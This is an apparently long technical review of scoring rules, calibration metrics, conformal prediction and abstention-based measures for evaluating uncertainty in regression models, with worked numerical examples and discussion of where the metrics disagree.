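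In the energy score, β controls how much large errors matter. For a model that returns only a single number, the score is the absolute error raised to the power β. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* compares five such models of a sine curve in a toy example. One is off by 0.1 everywhere. Another is exact except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2. At β = 0.2 the model with the rare large error ranks first, but at β = 2 it ranks fourth and the model with the constant small error ranks first. Their order reverses at a β of about 0.9.

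The interval score depends only on the two limits of the interval, so a distribution with one peak and a distribution with two get the same score if their limits are the same.

### Ten outcomes and two forecasts

Proper scores can disagree about the same data. Suppose nine outcomes are 0 and one is 6. Forecast A is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for every case, and forecast B has mean 0 and variance 9. Their mean scores are:

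| Score | Forecast A | Forecast B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLL | 2.72 | 2.22 | B |
| CRPS | 0.75 | 1.07 | A |
| Quadratic | −0.44 | −0.15 | A |
| Interval, 80% | 7.3 | 9.8 | A |
| Interval, 90% | 12.0 | 12.0 | Tie |
| Interval, 95% | 20.1 | 12.2 | B |

B's width worsens its score on each of the nine zeros and improves it on the outlier. Its NLL is worse by 1.10 on each zero, or 9.9 in total, but better by 14.9 on the outlier. Its CRPS is worse by 0.47 on each zero, or 4.2 in total, and better by only 1.1 on the outlier.

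B has the lower NLL whenever the outlier is beyond about 5, but it would have the higher CRPS even if the outlier were at 6,000. This is because the CRPS penalties grow at the same rate far from both forecasts, and B's advantage never exceeds 1.13. B would need about three outliers in every ten outcomes to have the lower CRPS.

Neither forecast is correct, so propriety does not determine which should score better. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so a larger test set would not resolve the disagreement. The choice of score has to depend on how the forecast will be used. If one large surprise is ruinous, the NLL or a 95% interval score is more relevant, while the CRPS suits a user whose losses grow in proportion to the error.

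### Too wide or too narrow

The disagreement in this example follows a general pattern that Buchweitz and colleagues proved. Suppose the true distribution is a standard Gaussian, and two forecasts have the right mean but the wrong standard deviation. One doubles it to 2 and the other halves it to 0.5. Their expected penalties exceed that of the true distribution by these amounts:

| Score | Standard deviation doubled | Standard deviation halved |
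| --- | --- | --- |
| NLL | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 |

The CRPS penalises the forecast that is too wide twice as much as the one that is too narrow. The excess penalty under the CRPS is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, where G is the true cumulative distribution function. This integral stays the same if forecast and truth swap places, so predicting a spread of 2 when the true spread is 1 gets the same excess penalty as predicting 1 when the true spread is 2. That second error is twice the scale of predicting 0.5 when the true spread is 1, and the CRPS doubles when the scale doubles.

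The same argument holds for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. The quadratic score has the opposite asymmetry, because it halves when the scale doubles. The NLL penalises narrow forecasts more for Gaussian, Laplace and exponential distributions, but wide ones more for the inverse gamma. The CRPS and the quadratic score penalise upward and downward shifts in location equally, and so does the NLL if the distribution is symmetric.

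Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts when they ranked ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in US states by both scores. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the NLL than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. Rankings from a retail sales competition shifted the same way. A benchmark that reports only the CRPS will therefore tend to favour overconfident models over equally flawed cautious ones.

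The asymmetry also gives forecasters a reason to hedge. If the noise level might change between training and testing, a forecaster can often lower the expected penalty by reporting a width that differs from the one seen in training, even though the score is proper.

### Comparing scores across datasets

Multiplying every target value by a constant c, for example by changing units, affects each score differently:

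| Score | Effect of multiplying targets by c | What the model must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLL | Adds log c | A density |
| CRPS | Multiplies by c | A cumulative distribution function or samples |
| Energy | Multiplies by cᵝ | Samples or a distribution |
| Quadratic | Divides by c | A density |
| Interval | Multiplies by c | Two limits |

A CRPS of 0.60 can't be interpreted without its unit, which here is mg/L. When CRPS is averaged across datasets, those with the largest numerical spread dominate the average, as they do with variance. With the quadratic score, the datasets with the narrowest distributions dominate.

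The NLL partly avoids this problem. Like differential entropy, it shifts by a constant when the unit changes, so the differences between models' scores stay the same. But its zero point depends on the unit. Network B's NLL of 1.42 becomes −5.49 in g/L, so it makes no sense to say that one model's NLL is 10% lower than another's.

The same issue arises within a single dataset when some inputs are noisier than others. Bolin and Wallin consider two outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If a model overestimates both standard deviations by the same percentage, the error on the noisier outcome raises the CRPS ten times as much as the error on the other, but both errors raise the NLL equally. When they modelled pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the mean CRPS. They note that this weighting can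 be desirable, since someone predicting cases of a disease may want populous counties to count for more. Where it is not desirable, they propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the expected error by the forecast's spread and adds a logarithmic penalty for that spread. The scaled CRPS is proper, but it is undefined for a model that returns a single number, because such a forecast has no spread.

The form of a model's output also limits which scores can be computed. A model that returns only samples or intervals has no density, so its NLL is undefined until someone constructs one. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) converts every model's output to a histogram, which makes density scores computable, but the scores then partly measure the conversion. The CRPS needs only samples, and it reduces to the absolute error when the model gives a single number. A test that includes models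 that return only intervals has to use the interval score, which discards the additional information in full distributions.

There are three common ways to put datasets on one scale, and each has a cost.

- **Standardising.** Testers subtract the mean of the training targets and divide by their standard deviation. This removes the unit and keeps the score proper, because the constants are fixed before testing. However, a few extreme training values can inflate the standard deviation and make every model's CRPS look small. Datasets on which all models predict well also contribute little to the average.
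- **Skill scores.** These express a model's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The reference's penalty also depends on the outcomes, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. For the Brier score, they cite a result that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The choice of reference still matters, and the method fails for the NLL, since a perfect forecast of a number has an NLL of minus infinity.
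- **Ranks.** Testers rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks. Units and outliers no longer matter, but a win by 0.1% counts as much as a win by half. A model's average rank can also change when someone adds or removes a competitor.

Even with these fixes, comparing scores from different test sets can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same cases, because some cases are easier to predict than others. Two papers that split the same solubility database differently may therefore report different scores for equally good models.

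### The score as a training objective

Developers also use these scores to train models, which affects later comparisons. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* tests this with TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions for new tables. TabPFN takes the training rows as part of its input and returns a histogram over the target. The researchers continued its training with different scores as the objective, including the CRPS, energy scores with several values of β, and squared error. They then evaluated every version on all the scores.

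Versions often did not do best on the score they were trained on. The version trained with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every β used for evaluation, while versions trained with larger values did not consistently score best at their own β. Training on squared error lowered the RMSE by about 1% on average, but it brought smaller gains, or losses, on a family of density-based scores that includes the quadratic score.

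The experiments do not separate the effects of the objective from those of training length, model capacity and other settings, so they do not show why β = 0.5 did so well. They do suggest that developers should try several training scores even when the evaluation score is fixed. They also complicate comparisons between methods, because if a deep ensemble trained on the NLL scores worse than a network trained on the CRPS, the cause may be the training score rather than how either method represents uncertainty.

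## What does calibration mean for a continuous target?

Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness, so a poor score does not show which of the two a model lacks. Testers therefore also use metrics aimed at calibration. For classifiers, the usual metric is the expected calibration error (ECE), which takes three steps:

1. Sort the test cases into bins by the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its top class.
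2. In each bin, compute the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

Suppose a solubility classifier is 90% confident about 600 compounds and gets 510 right, and is 60% confident about another 400 and gets 260 right. Its accuracy is 85% in the first bin and 65% in the second, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points in each bin and the ECE is 0.05. If a tester puts all the compounds in one bin, the average confidence is 78%, the accuracy is 77% and the ECE falls to 0.01.

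The ECE, the agreed metric for classification, also ignores every class except the one the model rates most likely. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three classes whose true probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The confidence of 0.4 is correct, so the ECE is zero in a large sample, although the model picked the wrong class as most likely. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that all the metrics it covers vary with the random choice of test data, so testers need resampling to judge whether a difference in scores is real.

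### Requirements that come apart

When there are only two classes, a forecast is a single probability, and Resin and colleagues show that many definitions of calibration then coincide. For numbers they differ. The strongest definition is auto-calibration, which requires that whenever a model issues a particular predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is very hard to check in regression, where two test cases rarely get exactly the same distribution. Testers check weaker requirements instead:

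- **Uniform PIT values.** The probability integral transform (PIT) is F(y), the predicted probability of a value at or below the observed one. If the forecasts are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- **Quantile calibration.** Among cases with the same predicted 90% quantile, 90% of outcomes are at or below it, and likewise for every other level.
- **Interval coverage.** The 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.
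- **Variance agreement.** The mean squared error equals the mean predicted variance.

A model can meet most of these and still be badly wrong. Suppose that for half of the compounds it predicts a uniform distribution of solubility from 0 to 20 mg/L, but the values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. For the other half it predicts a uniform distribution from 20 to 40 mg/L, but the values are spread evenly from 30 to 40. The PIT values run from 0 to 0.5 in the first half and from 0.5 to 1 in the second, so together they are uniform. Central intervals have the right coverage at every level, even within each half. The predicted variance and the mean squared error are both 33.3 in each half. Yet half of the predicted probability lies between 10 and 30 mg/L, where there are no outcomes. Of the four requirements, the model fails only quantile calibration, because every outcome in the first half is below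 the predicted median of 10.

### How testers compute the common measures

The simplest measure is the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals:

PICP = (1/n) Σ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ}

The PICP needs only the two limits lᵢ and uᵢ for each case, and its sampling error is easy to compute. With 1,000 test cases, correct 90% intervals give a PICP between 88% and 92% about 95% of the time. With 100 cases, the range is 84% to 96%.

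If a model reports only a standard deviation, testers must assume a shape for the distribution to get an interval. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) shows that an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations covers close to 95% of outcomes for the Gaussian and many heavy-tailed distributions. This agreement does not hold at other coverage levels. On 33 datasets of materials properties, the 95% intervals passed the coverage test on 18, failed on 5 and could not be tested reliably on 10. The intervals of ±1 standard deviation covered too many outcomes on all 33, so good coverage at one level is weak evidence of good coverage at others.

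PIT values test all levels at once, but calculating them requires the whole cumulative distribution function. If the laboratory measures the compound at 11 mg/L, the PIT value is 0.84 for network B and 0.31 for network C. Over a whole test set, a histogram of these values has peaks at both ends if the distributions are too narrow and a peak in the middle if they are too wide. When a model returns only quantiles, testers can count the outcomes between neighbouring quantiles, as *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) does for its histograms.

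A common summary of the PIT values is the calibration score:

calibration score = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

Here the pⱼ are chosen levels, such as 0.1 and 0.2, and p̂ⱼ is the share of PIT values at or below pⱼ. Some papers average the squared gaps instead of adding them. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) does this with ten levels, which makes the value ten times smaller. Another summary is the largest gap at any level, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Because a central interval has two ends, its coverage can be off by at most twice this distance. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) uses a bound of this kind and recommends reporting the distance with the average coverage error.

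The other three measures sort the test cases into bins by predicted standard deviation. In each bin, MV is the mean predicted variance, MSE is the mean squared error, and RMV and RMSE are their square roots.

- Expected normalized calibration error (ENCE): the average over bins of |RMSE − RMV| / RMV
- Uncertainty calibration error (UCE): the average over bins of |MSE − MV|, weighted by bin size
- Quantile calibration error (QCE): the average over bins of |c − τ|, weighted by bin size, where c is the share of outcomes inside the central interval at level τ

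Suppose two bins of equal size have RMVs of 1 and 2 mg/L and RMSEs of 1.2 and 1.8 mg/L. The ENCE is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. The UCE is (0.44 + 0.76)/2 = 0.60, in squared mg/L. Changing the unit to g/L would divide the UCE by a million.

The QCE usually assumes a Gaussian. It divides the squared error by the predicted variance and compares the result with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. At τ = 0.9 the threshold is 2.71, so the comparison checks whether the outcome is within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Despite its name, the QCE therefore measures the coverage of central intervals and does not distinguish outcomes that are too high from ones that are too low.

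| Measure | Output it needs | Choices that change its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PICP | Interval | Level |
| Calibration score | Cumulative distribution function or quantiles | Levels, weights, sum or average |
| QCE | Mean and variance | Bins, level, Gaussian assumption |
| ENCE | Mean and variance | Bins |
| UCE | Mean and variance | Bins, unit of the target |

### Calibrated but useless

The model that ignores the compound and always returns the distribution of all solubilities in the database passes all of these tests, not only the one for coverage. It even satisfies auto-calibration because, as Resin and colleagues explain, that definition requires calibration only relative to the information in the forecast itself, and this forecast contains no information about the compound.

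Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the solubilities follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The model's 90% interval then spans 6.6 logarithmic units, so the solubility at its upper end is about four million times the solubility at its lower end. A scoring rule does penalise this, as the model's expected CRPS is 1.13, compared with 0.39 for a calibrated Gaussian model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.7.

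Calibration can also improve while predictions get worse. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right images of a stereo camera. Adding noise to the images raised the average error from 1.01 to 5.50 pixels but lowered the calibration error, a version of the calibration score, from 0.27 to 0.17.

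### Right on average, wrong for half the inputs

Marginal coverage is the share of all test outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and conditional coverage is the same share at a fixed input or within a subgroup. For example, the noise might have a standard deviation of 1 mg/L for half of the compounds and 3 mg/L for the other half. If a model with correct means gives every compound a 90% interval of ±3.84 mg/L, the intervals cover practically 100% of the first half and 80% of the second. The marginal coverage is the intended 90%, but a chemist who works only with the noisier compounds gets misses 20% of the time instead of 10%.

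Binning by predicted uncertainty does not reveal this. If the model reports a standard deviation of 2.24 mg/L for every compound, its predicted variance is 5, which equals the mean squared error, (1 + 9)/2. All compounds have the same predicted uncertainty, so the bins mix the two halves and the ENCE is close to zero. To detect the problem, testers have to group the cases by something else, such as an input feature. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which deals with optical pulse measurements, suggests signal quality.

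Once the cases are grouped, testers can average the absolute gaps between each group's coverage and the target, which gives 0.10 in this example. Local failures can average out within large groups, but coverage estimates from small groups are noisy. With groups of 50, even perfect 90% intervals would show an average gap of about 3.4 percentage points. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) therefore aims for hundreds of cases in each group.

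To measure worst-slab coverage, testers search for a region of inputs where coverage is low instead of fixing the groups in advance. A slab is the set of input vectors x between two parallel planes, a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v is a direction. Testers draw many random directions, find the lowest-coverage slab in each among those containing at least a chosen share of the test cases, and report the lowest coverage over all directions.

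This search tends to find slabs whose coverage is low by chance, as well as real failures. If the true coverage is 90% everywhere and each slab holds 100 cases, the worst of 100 independent slabs would have a measured coverage of about 82%. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to choose the slab on one part of the data and measure its coverage on the rest. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for tabular models, splits its data this way and reports the result beside marginal coverage. The search still needs a lot of data when there are many features, and it does not suit categorical features.

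The classifier test in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* uses neither fixed groups nor slabs. With a suitable loss, the classifier's advantage over a constant guess estimates the average absolute gap between conditional coverage and the target. In one illustration, the estimate was 7.6 points for intervals with correct marginal coverage. The expected estimate can't exceed the true gap, since an imperfect classifier detects only part of it.

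### How bins, outliers and bias change the verdict

*Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) shows that the ENCE of a calibrated model grows with the square root of the number of bins. The RMSE in each bin fluctuates by chance, and the fluctuations don't cancel because the ENCE uses absolute values. If errors are Gaussian, a perfect model has an expected ENCE of roughly √(N/(πM)) for N bins and M test cases. With 5,000 cases, that is 2.5% for 10 bins, 5% for 36 bins and 8% for 100 bins. Two papers that use different numbers of bins could therefore report very different values for the same perfect model.

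The number of bins matters much less for a clearly miscalibrated model, because the gaps mostly have the same sign. Pernot proposes computing the ENCE for many values of N, fitting a straight line against √N, and checking whether the intercept is zero. For 13,885 predicted molecular energies, an earlier team had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The intercept was 1.9%, which is smaller but still not explained by chance. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises keeping at least 30 cases in each bin for this fit. Applied guidance, such as the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), now includes the warning about bins.

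Outliers can also make calibration tests disagree. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, compares two tests that follow from the same assumption. One compares the RMSE with the RMV over the whole test set. The other divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and checks that the mean of the squares is 1. The tests gave opposite results on five of nine datasets of physical and chemical properties, and agreed on only 14 of 33 further datasets.

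This happens because a few huge errors or predicted variances can dominate a mean of squares. The usual remedy, resampling the data to get a confidence interval, also becomes unreliable. In simulations with very heavy tails, a test that should have passed 95% of calibrated datasets passed only 65%. Pernot expects the ENCE and UCE to have the same problem, since binning by predicted uncertainty evens out the variances within a bin but not the errors. Coverage is more robust because each miss counts once, however large it is.

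The mean of the squared, scaled errors has a longer history in engineering, where engineers use it to check estimators such as the filters that track moving objects. They call it the ANEES and the property it tests credibility. In *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*, Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck connect the two literatures and show that the ANEES does not detect a bias of Δ when the predicted variance exceeds the true variance σ² by exactly Δ². For example, if outcomes follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a forecast with mean 3 and variance 10 has a perfect ANEES of 1.

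Walker and colleagues then applied the calibration metrics to such biased forecasts. The QCE behaved much like the ANEES and missed the bias. The UCE and ENCE did somewhat better, which Walker and colleagues attribute to binning, but neither reached zero for a perfect forecast. With the 40 samples per bin they used, chance alone produces an ENCE of about 9%. They recommend using several measures together and also extend the UCE to models that predict several numbers at once.

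### When the metrics contradict each other

Wibbeke and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these metrics. They trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real datasets, including wine quality and concrete strength, and on 10 noise-free synthetic ones. They ranked the datasets by each metric and compared the rankings. The metrics formed two main groups. One contained the RMSE, sharpness and scoring rules such as the NLL and CRPS, and the other contained the calibration score, QCE, ENCE and an average coverage error. On the real data, rankings by metrics from different groups were sometimes partly reversed relative to each other.

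Some of this disagreement is expected. A noisy dataset has a high CRPS even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so the first group largely ranks datasets by difficulty. The ENCE ranking also depends on dataset size. The smallest dataset has 164 rows, about 49 of them for testing. With ten bins, a perfect model with Gaussian errors would have an ENCE of about 25% on that dataset, compared with 2% on the largest.

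Their next experiment is harder to explain away, because it compares each model with itself. They applied four recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's uncertainty:

- isotonic regression, which reshapes the cumulative distribution function
- variance scaling
- two methods based on Gaussian processes

For nearly every dataset and method, recalibration improved at least one metric by more than 3% and worsened another by more than 3%. A developer could therefore present almost any recalibration as a success by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

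To find out which metrics to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated calibrated predictions and then introduced errors, for example by shrinking all standard deviations by 10% or by distorting the means and standard deviations together. The ENCE, the UCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) detected these errors most consistently. Among the scoring rules, only the NLL reliably detected errors in the means. Wibbeke and colleagues found the CWC the most stable but recommend the ENCE, partly because it does not depend on a single confidence level. They also advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

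However, the 3% threshold puts scoring rules at a disadvantage. Shrinking a correct Gaussian's standard deviation by 10% raises its expected CRPS by only about 0.3%, because most of the score comes from noise that no model can remove. Its calibration error starts near zero, so the same shrinkage raises that error by a large percentage. The simulation also drew the predictions around the true values. Shrinking a noisy prediction by 10% can bring it closer to the truth, so an improved score after such a change was not necessarily wrong.

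The case for the CWC is weaker than its detection record suggests. When coverage (PICP) reaches the intended level λ, the CWC is the mean interval width divided by the range of the target. Below that level, this ratio is multiplied by 1 + exp(−50(PICP − λ)). If λ is 90%, a drop in coverage from 90.0% to 89.9%, or one case in a thousand, doubles the CWC. A model that returns intervals of zero width gets the best possible CWC, 0, even if it never covers an outcome.

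The ENCE also has problems. Wibbeke and colleagues say it needs no hyperparameters, but users must choose the bins, and on their synthetic datasets its ranking conflicted with those of most other metrics. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared four metrics, mainly on small synthetic problems, and preferred a different one, the calibration error based on PIT values, because it stabilized with the fewest test cases and was the easiest to interpret. They did not test the ENCE, and stability is a different criterion from detecting damage, so the two studies do not establish which metric is best.

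### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction makes marginal coverage correct by construction, for any model. The simplest version sets aside n cases that were not used for training:

1. Compute the model's absolute error on each of these cases.
2. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For each new case, return the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

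The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest held-out error, so the new error is at most q with probability 900/1,000, or 90% (ignoring ties). This holds even if the model is inaccurate or the noise is not Gaussian. If the new compounds come from a different chemical family, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee does not hold.

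The 90% coverage is an average over new cases and over possible held-out sets. For any one set of 999 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point. The guarantee is also only marginal, so coverage can be higher for some inputs and lower for others. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without strong assumptions about the data.

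Marginal coverage cannot rank conformal methods, because the procedure covers 90% of outcomes whether it is applied to the best available network or to a model that always returns the same prediction. If one method covers 90.4% of 1,000 test cases and another 89.7%, the difference is well within what chance would produce. CREDO, the credal method that widens or narrows its intervals by a constant, has the same guarantee, so its marginal coverage is not evidence that the credal set helped.

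Average width separates the useless model from the good one, but it can favor the wrong intervals. In the example with noise of 1 and 3 mg/L, intervals with 90% coverage in both halves have an average width of 6.6 mg/L. The narrowest intervals with 90% marginal coverage average 6.3 mg/L, but they cover 96% of the quiet half and only 84% of the noisy half. The interval score avoids this problem because the correct limits at each input give the best expected score.

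## Does the uncertainty rise where the errors are large?

The simplest conformal intervals have the same width for every compound, so they can have perfect marginal coverage and still not help a chemist decide which compounds to measure. Researchers therefore check ranking separately by comparing the order of a model's uncertainties with the order of its errors. The most common test is selective prediction, in which the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs and researchers measure the error on the rest.

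### Abstention in classification

A classifier's prediction is either right or wrong, so its error is 0 or 1. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes this 0/1 loss as the typical choice. Testers sort the cases by confidence and compute the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. Plotting these error rates gives the risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases on which the model makes a prediction, and is unrelated to the coverage of intervals.

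The solubility classifier from the previous section was right about 510 of its 600 most confident predictions and 260 of the other 400. Its error rate is 23% on all 1,000 compounds and 15% if it abstains on the less confident 400.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), it estimates the expected error rate when the share of cases retained is chosen at random. For the solubility classifier, the AURC is about 0.17, compared with 0.23 for a random ordering and 0.03 for an ordering that puts every correct prediction first.

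AURC, though standard, is calculated in more than one way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its method of normalising the area gives slightly higher values than the usual method, and that pooling the predictions of five separately calibrated models can give a different AURC from averaging the five models' AURCs. In addition to AURC, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the error rates with 80% and 90% of cases retained, which are easier to relate to a decision.

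### Abstention with graded errors

*SelectiveNet* (2019), which introduced a neural network with a built-in option to abstain, uses the same definitions for classification and regression, except for the loss. In regression, however, an error can be any size and is measured in the units of the target.

Suppose a model has predicted the solubility of six compounds:

| Compound | Predicted standard deviation (mg/L) | Absolute error (mg/L) |
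| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |

To draw a rejection curve, researchers remove the compound with the most uncertain prediction, compute the mean squared error (MSE) of the rest, and repeat. They compare this curve with two others. For one, they remove compounds in order of actual error, largest first (the "oracle" order). For the other, they remove compounds at random, which leaves the expected MSE unchanged.

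| Compounds retained | MSE, by uncertainty | MSE, oracle | MSE, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 22.7 |
| Average | 14.1 | 8.2 | 22.7 |

Three summaries of such data are common.

**The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR)**, in the version used here, is the gap between the model and the oracle divided by the gap between random order and the oracle, or (14.1 − 8.2)/(22.7 − 8.2) = 0.41. A value of 0 means the model matches the oracle, and 1 means it is no better than random order. Some papers report one minus this ratio, so that higher is better.

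**The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE)** also measures the gap to the oracle, but divides it by the error on the full test set. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues gave what they believe is its first formal definition:

AUSE = (1/MAE) ∫ [MAE_U(a) − MAE_O(a)] da

Here MAE is the mean absolute error on all cases, a is the share of cases removed, and MAE_U and MAE_O are the mean absolute errors on the cases that remain after removing those with the highest uncertainty and those with the largest actual error, respectively. For the six compounds the AUSE is 0.23, while removing cases in random order would give 0.42. The value for random order differs between datasets, so an AUSE is hard to interpret without it.

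**Spearman correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the uncertainties and the ranks of the absolute errors. It is 0.37 in this example. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that the AUSE, unlike Spearman correlation, penalises misranking a large error more than misranking a small one.

That sensitivity lets outliers dominate the curve. If the error on compound 2 were 90 mg/L instead of 9, the order of the errors would not change and the Spearman correlation would still be 0.37. But the PRR would fall from 0.41 to 0.24, an apparent improvement. The PRR would then depend almost entirely on how early the tester removes compound 2. No single case can have this much influence on a classifier's curve, because each mistake counts once.

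The result also depends on the loss and on how many predictions are removed. The PRR for the six compounds is 0.56 with absolute errors instead of squared ones, and 0.52 with squared errors if the tester stops after removing half of the compounds. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses R², which compares the MSE with the variance of the targets. R² can mislead under abstention, because the retained targets may vary less than the full set. If abstention reduces the MSE from 1 to 0.5 and the variance of the targets from 10 to 2, R² falls from 0.90 to 0.75 even though the retained predictions are more accurate on average than the full set.

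### Why a perfect model falls short of the oracle

Suppose a model predicts the true mean and standard deviation for every compound. Its best strategy under squared error would be to abstain where the variance is highest. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) cites a proof that the best rule predicts only where the conditional variance is below a threshold. The model would still not match the oracle, because each actual error is a random draw.

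If two compounds have Gaussian errors with standard deviations σ₁ < σ₂, the chance that the first has the larger error is (2/π) arctan(σ₁/σ₂). This chance is 37% for standard deviations of 2 and 3 mg/L, and still 6% for 1 and 10 mg/L.

These reversals limit the correlation that even correct uncertainties can reach. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, drew simulated errors from Gaussians with known standard deviations and found a Spearman correlation of only 0.55 between the errors and the standard deviations. When they kept only standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data, the correlation fell to 0.31. They also report that one team took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign that its uncertainties were useful, while another took 0.52 as a warning not to rely on uncertainties for ranking.

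If the noise level is the same for every input, even a correct model scores no better than random order on AUSE and Spearman correlation. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues simulated such data and scored the true distribution. Its AUSE was 0.59, the value random order gives for Gaussian errors, and its Spearman correlation was about zero. A poor AUSE may therefore mean that the model has learned nothing about where its errors are large, or that the noise level doesn't depend on the input.

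A wrong model can also come close to the oracle. In another of their simulations, each outcome lay on one of two branches, and an ensemble predicted the midpoint, so its error was always about half the distance between the branches. Its predicted variance tracked that distance. The ensemble had a nearly perfect AUSE of 0.007, compared with 0.52 for the true distribution. The true distribution had the better negative log-likelihood, −0.79 compared with 0.81 for the ensemble.

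Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues (2024) compared the AUSE, Spearman correlation, the calibration error and the NLL, and recommended the AUSE over Spearman correlation. Part of their evidence looks unsound. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.03 for the true distribution on data whose noise varied with the input. The noise had a standard deviation proportional to |cos(1.5πx)|, so the correlation should be about 0.5 for evenly spread inputs. The AUSE of 0.23 on the same data also shows that larger uncertainties tended to go with larger errors. A better-supported objection is that Spearman correlation ignores the size of the errors.

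### A more realistic reference

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, proposes replacing the oracle with the curve that a correct model would be expected to produce. To match the oracle, each error would have to equal plus or minus its stated uncertainty, or at least follow the same order, which is very unlikely for random errors. The alternative takes four steps:

1. Draw an artificial error for each test case from a distribution with mean zero and the predicted standard deviation.
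2. Compute the rejection curve for these artificial errors.
3. Repeat several hundred times, and take the average curve and the band that contains 95% of the curves.
4. Compare the curve for the real errors with this average and band.

For squared errors, we can calculate the expected curve without simulation, because it is the mean predicted variance of the retained cases. For the six compounds, it is 23.2, 18.0, 13.5, 9.7, 6.5 and 4.0. The model looked mediocre compared with the oracle, but its actual curve (22.7, 24.0, 9.8, 12.7, 6.5 and 9.0) moves above and below the expected one, which is unsurprising with so few cases.

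The new reference also makes the test sensitive to the scale of the standard deviations. Doubling all of a model's standard deviations does not change the order of rejection or the oracle's curve, but it quadruples the expected MSE. Pernot applied the method to a random forest that predicted how impurities diffuse through materials, and summed the distances between the real and expected curves. The sum was 9.5, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 1.1. It was this high because the standard deviations were about √2 times too large. Dividing them by √2 reduced the sum to 0.77, within the new limit of 0.83.

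The method does not need bins, which helped with a second dataset, on the stability of minerals called perovskites. In that dataset, a cluster of cases had errors below 10⁻⁸, and the rejection curve dropped sharply to zero. An earlier team's calibration plot with 15 bins had not revealed the cluster.

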